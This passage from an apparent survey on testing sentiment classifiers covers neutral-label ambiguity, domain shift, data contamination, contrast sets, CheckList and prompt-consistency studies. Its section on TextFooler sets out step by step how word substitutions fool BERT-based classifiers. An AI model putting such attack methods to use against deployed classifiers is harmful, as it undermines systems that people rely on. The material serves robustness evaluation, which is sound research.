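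Much of the remaining difficulty lies in the third class. Potts and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on a mixture of review datasets and measured each class separately with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test set | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 89.0 | 84.1 | 43.5 |
| Yelp | 90.5 | 89.1 | 59.4 |
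| Amazon | 89.4 | 86.6 | 53.7 |

The model had been trained on data from all three sources, so distribution shift cannot explain the low neutral scores. Potts and colleagues attribute them to the neutral label. A three-star review may express no opinion, mix praise with complaints, or come from a customer who could not decide. In SST, readers probably also chose the middle of the scale when they were unsure what the author meant.

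To check this, they had five workers relabel each sentence in SST's validation set, with separate options for no sentiment and mixed sentiment. The workers' majority agreed with 83% of the original positive labels and 84% of the negative ones. The 229 neutral sentences came out very differently:

| New majority label | Sentences that SST calls neutral |
|---|---|
| Positive | 64 |
| Negative | 57 |
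| No sentiment | 44 |
| Mixed | 39 |
| No majority | 25 |

By these figures, T5-large's 75.2% on SST is no worse than a careful reader might get, although the model may make different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues removed the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences, which left 1,067 of SST's 2,210 test sentences and doubled the neutral share from 18% to 36%. Suppose a reader labels all 678 strongly positive or negative sentences correctly and treats the 389 neutral ones as Potts and colleagues' workers did. The reader would match SST's label on 19% of the neutral sentences if they answer "neutral" only when there is no sentiment, and on 47% if they also answer "neutral" for mixed and disputed sentences. Their overall accuracy would then be between 71% and 81%, a range that includes T5-large's score.

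Yuan and colleagues also removed two-star and four-star reviews from Amazon and Yelp. That makes the classes easier to tell apart and probably raises the accuracies of 90.9% and 89.3% in the first table. A shop that runs the classifier on all its reviews should expect lower accuracy.

DynaSent defines neutral more narrowly, as a sentence that conveys nothing about the author's positive or negative feelings, such as "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." A classifier trained on three-star reviews has mostly learned to recognise lukewarm or mixed opinions, but a third of DynaSent's test sentences are neutral by DynaSent's definition. When Potts and colleagues trained their model on more and more DynaSent sentences, its neutral score rose steadily on DynaSent and fell sharply on SST, Yelp and Amazon. Because the two definitions conflict, one classifier cannot satisfy both, however robust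 it is.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Moving from Amazon to DynaSent involves both, and moving to tweets probably does too. A small model trained on IMDb reached 81.3% on two-class tweets, while the much larger T5-large reached 49.9% on three-class tweets. The experiments differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that the neutral class accounts for much of the drop on tweets.

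### Choosing test data by how far a model falls

The average drop on BOSS is hard to interpret because of the benchmark's last rule. T5-large averages 57.5% on the three test sets that Yuan and colleagues chose, 33 points below its Amazon score, and 92.5% on the three they rejected, slightly above its Amazon score. As with ImageNet-A, the selection largely determined the result, so neither average estimates how much a classifier's score would drop on a new source. DynaSent went through two such selections. Potts and colleagues built its test sets so that the models they used scored no better than chance, and Yuan and colleagues then picked it partly because T5-large did badly on it.

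The rule does have a purpose, because a test on which every model scores 93% cannot show whether a new training method helps, and BOSS leaves plenty of room for improvement. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare five methods meant to make models more robust. The best of them raised the DynaSent score by 0.6 points and the SST score by 1.5. A method that combines several models gained 5 points on tweets, but its accuracy on Amazon fell from 91% to 51%. Conflicting definitions of "neutral" may cause much of the loss, which would help explain why general training methods recover so little.

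To find out why a particular classifier loses accuracy on tweets, a researcher can have the same readers label three samples under the same instructions: whole Amazon reviews, single sentences from Amazon reviews, and tweets. Suppose the classifier scores 91% on whole reviews with star labels, 80% on whole reviews with the readers' labels, 62% on the single sentences and 55% on the tweets. The change in labels then accounts for 11 points of the drop, the change from whole reviews to single sentences for 18, and the change from review sentences to tweets for only 7. With 500 items in each sample, the margin of error on the lower scores is about 4 points, so confirming the 7-point drop would take more data. New labels and some training on short texts could recover most of the loss, even without training on tweets.

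### Opinions that two labels leave out

IMDb and SST-2 have no neutral class, so their scores don't measure how a classifier handles text that is neither positive nor negative. Such sentences are common in reviews. When Potts and colleagues had workers label 94,459 sentences from Yelp for DynaSent's training set, the majority label was "no sentiment" for 48% of them, and another 15% were mixed or had no majority label. A two-class dataset has no correct label for sentences in either group. The sample is not typical, because half of the sentences came from reviews whose stars contradicted a classifier's prediction.

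Many texts also contain opinions about several things. Three workers labelled "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" as "mixed" and two labelled it "negative". A restaurant owner would want to know that the reviewer liked the food but not the hostesses' attitude. Some datasets therefore have annotators judge the sentiment towards one item at a time. Under the instructions for *YASO* (2020), a dataset of reviews with marked items, annotators label "The food was tasty but expensive" as mixed towards the food and "The food was served" as expressing no sentiment. A classifier that gives one answer per review cannot make these distinctions, even if it is highly accurate on IMDb.

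Irony is a different problem, because an ironic review usually does have a correct label. For example, "Great, another update that deletes my playlists" is negative. But the standard datasets don't mark which texts are ironic, and misreading all of them would lower a classifier's overall accuracy only by their share of the test set. A tester who expects sarcastic complaints has to collect and mark some to measure the classifier's error rate on them.

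The lack of a neutral class can also lower the score of a model that predicts one. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) report in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* that GPT-3.5 often answered "neutral" on IMDb, and each of these answers counted as an error. They suspect that the model had earlier been trained on sentiment tasks with a neutral option.

Suppose a model answers "neutral" for 60 of 1,000 IMDb reviews and gets 912 of the other 940 right. Its standard score is 91.2%, but its accuracy on the reviews it labels positive or negative is 97.0%. People might also disagree about the 60 reviews, as they did about the 552 IMDb test reviews for which Northcutt and colleagues found no majority. A tester should report how often the model answers "neutral", its accuracy on the rest, and its accuracy when "neutral" is not allowed. Which of these matters depends on whether the deployed system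 can pass doubtful reviews to a person.

### Language models across domains and languages

A general language model can label reviews from instructions alone, without learning any one dataset's definition of "neutral". Yuan and colleagues compared several such models from 2023 with T5 models trained on Amazon reviews.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | Tweets | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on Amazon | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 |
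| T5-3B, trained on Amazon | 90.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, with Amazon examples in the prompt | 84.3 | 55.2 | 42.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 85.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Amazon examples in the prompt | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo does worse than the trained models on Amazon but far better on DynaSent and tweets. Size alone does not explain this, since T5-3B has nearly four times as many parameters as T5-large but scores only 4 points higher on DynaSent. Part of the explanation is probably that GPT-3.5 Turbo applies "neutral" in its everyday sense, which fits DynaSent better than it fits three-star reviews. On SST, where the neutral label is least reliable, GPT-3.5 Turbo is less than 2 points ahead of T5-large.

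These models are now far behind the best, so the table is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting current scores. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more fields and languages, but their results cannot be compared directly with those from BOSS because they use different datasets. In finance, *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that general models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can beat FinBERT, a model specialised for financial text, with few or no financial training examples. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compares twelve models, from word lists to open language models, on benchmark data and real earnings announcements, because it is unclear whether better benchmark scores make a model more useful in financial research.

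The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites work in which GPT models matched or beat earlier fine-tuned classifiers across 12 languages, and a comparison on 26 datasets in which language models did well on simple sentiment tasks but trailed small fine-tuned models on more complex ones. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025) similarly reports from earlier research that models do well without training examples when there are two or three classes, but have more trouble naming emotions, where the classes are more numerous and more alike. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), which compares prompted and fine-tuned models on three-class Turkish sentiment, stresses the need for realistic test conditions.

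The evidence favours language models for fields and languages with few labelled texts. If a company has thousands of labelled reviews, a small classifier trained on them may match its labelling rules more closely than a language model does. The company can check by running both on the same few hundred texts.

### Test reviews in the training data

All of these comparisons assume that the test texts were not in the model's training data. A tester can check this for a classifier trained only on Amazon reviews, but a language model trained on much of the public web may have IMDb reviews in its training data. IMDb's website shows the reviewer's star rating beside the review, so a copy of the page would also contain the label.

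Gupta and colleagues note that Flan-T5's instruction-tuning data include IMDb's training set, so IMDb is in-distribution for Flan-T5 even if none of the 25,000 test reviews were in the data. For Mistral-7B, they cite its developers' statement that its instruction data leave out such standard training sets, but the web text used to pretrain the model may still include film reviews.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of contamination, meaning test items in the training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes three kinds of check:

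- Researchers look at the words in a text that the model finds least likely. If even these have a high probability, the model may have seen the text before.
- They make slightly altered copies of a test item and see whether the model can pick out the original.
- They compare the probability the model gives to the dataset in its published order with the probability it gives to a shuffled version.

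According to the same paper, methods that don't search the training data have not detected contamination accurately. If such a method finds no contamination, that is therefore only weak evidence that IMDb or SST-2 was absent from the training data.

A model may have learned about the films in training even if it has not seen the test reviews. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) gave three leading models only a film's title and year and asked them multiple-choice questions about it. GPT-5.5, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39% to 41% correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. If the models picked at random whenever they had not learned the answer, they had learned the answers to about a fifth of the questions. They scored higher on commonly discussed subjects such as symbolism than on visual details.

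A model that recognises a notorious flop in a review could answer "negative" because of the film's reputation rather than the reviewer's words. The film questions do not show that models do this. A tester could check by replacing titles and the names of actors and characters with neutral placeholders and scoring the same reviews again. The most useful reviews for this test are those that go against the general opinion of the film, because a model that relies on reputation would get them wrong.

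Contamination can add little to a score on IMDb, where classifiers already exceed 95% by learning from the training reviews. It could matter more on DynaSent, which Potts and colleagues published with its labels in 2020. Memorisation might explain part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27-point lead there, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it may inflate such results. They consider time the only certain distribution shift for a language model, and recommend testing on data released after its training data end. New reviews also mention new products and use new slang, such as "mid" for mediocre, so a model may score lower on them either because it hasn't memorised the answers or because the language has changed. Testing an older classifier with known training data on the same old and new reviews helps to distinguish these causes. If both models' scores fall by about the same amount, the new reviews are probably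 harder, but if only the language model's score falls, memorisation is the likelier explanation.

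## Testing sentiment classifiers with edited sentences and reworded prompts

New reviews differ from old ones in subject, vocabulary and difficulty, so a drop in accuracy on them can have several causes. A tester can rule most of these out by editing a review and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. Some edits should reverse the answer, such as changing "I loved it" to "I hated it", and others should not change it, such as correcting a spelling mistake. Testers need both kinds, because a classifier that labels every review "positive" would pass every test of the second kind.

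### Edits that should reverse the answer

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite 2,440 IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. The results are known as counterfactual reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", and raised the rating in the text from three stars to eight. Others added sarcastic quotation marks, or changed the description of a world from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

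The table shows accuracy on 488 test reviews in their original and revised versions. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word. BERT is a language model from 2018 that takes the surrounding words into account.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
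| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both of these | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Its word weights, which treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, help explain this result. A worker who turns a complaint about a horror film into praise has no reason to delete "horror", so the word's negative weight then favors the wrong label. If a classifier trains on both versions, "horror" appears about equally often with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

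BERT's accuracy fell only 5 points on the revised reviews, perhaps because it had already learned from a much larger body of text. Training on the combined data also made it about 4 to 5 points more accurate on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets than training on the same number of original reviews.

The workers' edits have patterns of their own, so shortcuts in the original reviews do not explain the whole drop. The SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, higher than any SVM in the table scored on the originals. BERT also learned to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the words that express the opinion. A test made from their edits checks only whether a classifier responds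 to those words.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts who know the dataset write the edits instead. They call the edited versions of an original item a contrast set. For IMDb, three annotators spent about 70 hours on 588 reviews, including the 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. In one edit, a reviewer who was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end" became one who was "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy by the end". Both versions mention that the film had received a bad review, which could mislead a classifier that only looks for negative words.

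BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. The researchers also tested themselves, using reviews that others had edited, and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so people found the two sets about equally easy. BERT had scored higher, 88.3%, on the crowd workers' versions, but a 4-point difference is within sampling error for 488 reviews.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of reviews for which the model labels both versions correctly. BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, so it almost never got both wrong. Because there are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, getting exactly one version right means giving both the same label. Reversing the opinion therefore left BERT's answer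 unchanged for more than a fifth of the reviews.

A high consistency score is weaker evidence than a low one. As Gardner and colleagues note, a contrast set can show that a model is wrong about texts close to a test item, but not that it is right about all of them, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Checking one ability at a time

Rewriting a review may involve negation, sarcasm and new adjectives all at once, so a wrong answer does not reveal which of them the classifier cannot handle. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software engineering, where programmers test one function of a program at a time. Their tool, CheckList, offers three types of test:

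- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another, and counts every changed answer as a failure.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for example, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

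Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so a tester can run them on any collection of reviews or tweets. For the functionality tests, the tester can write a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a noun. With 10 negations, 20 verbs and 30 nouns, the software produces 6,000 sentences like "I didn't love the food."

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and two models trained on SST-2, BERT and its improved version RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of cases each failed.

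| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
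| Neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

BERT scored 92.7% on SST-2 and RoBERTa 94.8%, but they differed by 78 points on sentences that end by negating a negative expectation. This construction, like irony, is rare, so a standard test set can hide a model's weakness on it.

The last row mostly reflects the training data, SST-2, which has no neutral class. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted an answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. BERT and RoBERTa had been trained to label sentences as either positive or negative, so their probabilities seldom fell in that range.

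Testing with templates works well for finding faults. In one experiment, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. However, the failure rates on these tests do not estimate how often a classifier misreads real reviews. Sentences from one template share a construction, so 6,000 of them may reveal little more than a few dozen would. Writing several templates for each ability gives better evidence than filling one template with more words.

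### Sentences written to fool a classifier

Templates cover only the constructions that the tester thinks of. To build DynaSent, Potts and colleagues instead worked in two rounds, first searching for sentences that a classifier got wrong and then having many people write more.

In the first round, Model 0, a RoBERTa classifier trained on existing review datasets, classified sentences from a collection of eight million Yelp reviews. The selection favoured sentences from one-star reviews that Model 0 classified as positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it classified as negative. A bad review can contain a positive sentence, so five workers labelled each selected sentence. For example, Model 0 labelled "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" negative, but four of the five workers labelled it positive.

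For the second round, Potts and colleagues trained a new classifier, Model 1, on the first-round sentences as well as the reviews. Workers tried to write sentences that Model 1 would get wrong and other people would get right. They saw Model 1's answer after each attempt and could try again. Model 1 mislabelled about 19% of the resulting sentences, including "This concept is really cool in name only", which it labelled positive.

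Workers who wrote sentences from scratch tended to repeat tricks that had worked before. Dozens of their sentences attributed an opinion to other people and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A classifier could learn this pattern and score higher without improving at anything else. Potts and colleagues therefore gave workers a real Yelp sentence to edit, which produced longer and more varied sentences, and used only the edited sentences in the second-round test set.

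At least four of five workers agreed on the label of every test sentence in both rounds, so the labels are more reliable than SST's. Potts and colleagues estimate human F1 at 88 on the first round and 90 on the second. These estimates are conservative, since nearly half of the workers never disagreed with the majority.

DynaSent's test sets cannot be used to rank the two classifiers whose errors were used to build them. On the first-round set, built from Model 0's mistakes, Model 0 has an F1 score of 33 by design, while Model 1 scores 81. On the second-round set, built from Model 1's mistakes, Model 1 scores 33 by design and Model 0 scores 57. ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNets in the same way.

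### Substituting words automatically

People need several minutes to rewrite a review, whereas a program can try hundreds of small edits in that time. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It needs no access to the classifier's internal calculations, only to its answers and their probabilities. For a review x with the correct label y, it works as follows:

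1. It deletes each word w in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label falls: importance(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w). If the deletion changes the answer, it adds the rise in the probability of the wrong label.
2. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 words with similar meanings. It finds them with word vectors, which researchers have adjusted so that synonyms lie close together.
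3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, according to a model that compares whole sentences.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most and moves on to the next word.

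One original sentence was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", an older neural network's classification changed from negative to positive.

On IMDb, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average-length review. It queried BERT 1,134 times per review, so a service that limits queries would be harder to attack this way. On single sentences from film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about three words in twenty.

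Most of TextFooler's edits worked only on the classifier they were made for. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the edited IMDb reviews that had fooled the older network, it classified 87.9% of them correctly. A fixed collection of edited reviews is therefore a poor test of how well a new classifier would withstand someone who can query it repeatedly. Testing that requires running the search against the new classifier itself, as with pixel attacks.

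### Whether the edits keep the correct label

A substitution that reverses the opinion in a review makes the old label wrong, so a classifier that changes its answer may be correct. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which keeps some of the praise but would look odd to readers.

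Jin and colleagues had checked their own edits and got more favourable results. When people labelled 100 film-review sentences before and after editing, the labels matched in 92% of cases, and the pairs scored 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 4 ("agree") that they consider the minimum. In half of the texts, a grammar checker also found more errors after editing. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences could tell which were which 69% of the time.

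The wording of the question probably explains much of the disagreement, since people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. The two studies also measured different things. A sentiment test requires the label to stay correct, and an edit can distort a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment, as when "ride" becomes "motorbike". An average of 3.28 for meaning is therefore compatible with 92% agreement on the label.

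Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits. They required the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the originals, using thresholds chosen from people's ratings, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the results for BERT. Attack success is the share of correctly classified texts for which the program found an edit that changed BERT's classification.

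| | IMDb | Yelp | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved, strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Attacks with these success rates would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that scores 91% on IMDb to about 14% with the original limits and 78% with the strict ones. The true figure for label-preserving substitutions probably lies in between, because the original limits allow edits that change the label, while the strict ones also exclude many that preserve it. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the strict limit on word similarity, the attack success rate on IMDb rose again to 87.1%, so the measured robustness depends heavily on which words count as synonyms.

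For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check the edited sentences. They built their dataset, AdvGLUE, by applying 14 attack methods to five of the language tests in GLUE, including SST-2. For the automatic attacks, they kept only edits that fooled all three of their target models, which were based on BERT and RoBERTa, and they rejected word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five workers then labelled each remaining sentence, which stayed in the dataset only if at least four chose the original label. These filters reduced TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 95.4% to 9.0%.

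Human judges rejected between half and 70% of the generated examples they saw, which is enough to make unchecked attack scores unreliable. They rejected 30% to 40% for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. The paper's abstract describes around 90% of the generated examples as invalid, which overstates what the judges found. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words, and neither reason makes a label wrong.

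On AdvGLUE's 1,420 SST-2 sentences, the large version of BERT scored 33.0%, RoBERTa 58.5% and the best model, ALBERT, 66.8%. Most of the sentences were included because similar models had misclassified them, which is why BERT scored below the 50% expected from guessing. For comparison, a randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority about 87% of the time. The models date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The finding about invalid edits is more lasting because it concerns the test items and so applies whichever model is tested.

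### Rewording the prompt for a language model

A current language model can classify a review from a prompt containing instructions, the review and sometimes a few labelled examples. Rewording the instructions can therefore change its answer, even if the review stays the same. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues measured how often this happens by running nine open-weight language models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, including IMDb.

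Each example appeared in 24 versions, which combined two wordings of the prompt, either two or four labelled examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. The noise settings were no noise, spaces replaced with another character such as a tab, and random strings added at the beginning and end. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A model was consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

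On IMDb, the nine models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Both were lower on harder datasets. Across all models and datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness follows from competence at a task. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that very high accuracy indicates that a model is ready for use.

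Consistency is still worth measuring separately from accuracy. The link between the two is convincing, but models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracies were within a point of each other.

The comparison with chance is also less impressive than it looks, because it assumes that a model makes its errors independently in each version. Under that assumption, a model with 97% accuracy would answer all 24 versions correctly for 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate such baselines for each model on IMDb and get 33% to 54%, far below the measured consistency. But errors are rarely independent, because some reviews are ambiguous or mislabelled in every version. A model that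 got the same 3% of reviews wrong in every version would have 97% accuracy and 100% consistency.

The least consistent model gave at least one differing answer on 19 of the 100 IMDb reviews. That matters to a company that needs the same review to get the same label after a software update. Checking accuracy under each prompt would not have revealed the problem, because about as many answers became right as became wrong, and none of the four kinds of variation had a statistically significant effect on average IMDb accuracy.

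Rewording may not have caused all 19. The temperature was above zero in every version, so a model could answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. The answers were also compared as text, so a model that sometimes added a few words to its label could count as inconsistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions but not the reviews, and they did not search for the prompt most likely to cause an error. They acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks, changes in meaning or closed models. A model that gives the same answer under all 24 prompts could still give that answer after the review is edited to reverse its opinion. A model that had memorised the labels of IMDb reviews would be consistent under any prompt. Newly written contrast edits would help detect memorisation, because they make the memorised label wrong.

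### Building and reporting an edit test

The edits should reflect the text the classifier will process in use. A shop that sorts customers' comments might change product names, add typing mistakes and test negation. A review site that expects manipulation also needs to search automatically for edits that fool its own classifier. For each of a few hundred reviews from the intended source, an editor can write one version that reverses the opinion and one that leaves it unchanged. Editors should not see the classifier's answers while they work, as Gardner and colleagues advise, because their edits would tend to target that classifier's particular weaknesses.

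Other people then have to verify the edits. Five readers can label a shuffled mix of originals and edited versions without knowing which is which or what label the editor intended. The tester keeps a review only if at least four readers choose the intended label for every version of it. Applying this rule only to the edited versions would leave more doubtful labels among the originals and make the classifier's drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. The tester should report how many edits the readers rejected.

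When a program searches for edits automatically, readers need to check only the edits that changed the classifier's answer. An attack counts as successful only if the original label is still correct for the edited sentence. The number of successful attacks is a minimum, because a program like TextFooler stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's answer. If readers reject that edit, the program might have found a valid one by continuing.

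Consistency should be reported alongside accuracy because it shows what kind of mistake a classifier makes. The figures below are invented results for two classifiers on 300 reviews.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 95% | 94% |
| Accuracy after the opinion is reversed | 80% | 92% |
| Both of these versions right | 76% | 88% |
| Same answer after a harmless edit | 99% | 90% |

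Classifier A gives the same answer for 23% of the reviews when the opinion is reversed. It gets only the original right in 19% and only the edited version right in the other 4%. Classifier B makes this mistake on 10% of the reviews, but it also changes its answer after 10% of harmless edits. B is the better choice for catching complaints phrased in unusual ways, while A is better for reviews full of typing mistakes. With 300 reviews, the "both right" figures have margins of error of about 4 to 5 points, so the 12-point gap between the classifiers is larger than chance would explain.

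For a language model, the tester should also run every review under several prompts and report the average accuracy, the lowest accuracy and the share of reviews that get the same answer under every prompt. The tester should report the number of prompts too, because that share tends to fall as prompts are added. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance of producing a different answer, 90% of reviews would be consistent over five prompts but only 62% over 24. For comparison, the tester should run one unchanged prompt the same number of times, since any changes in those answers can't be caused by the wording.
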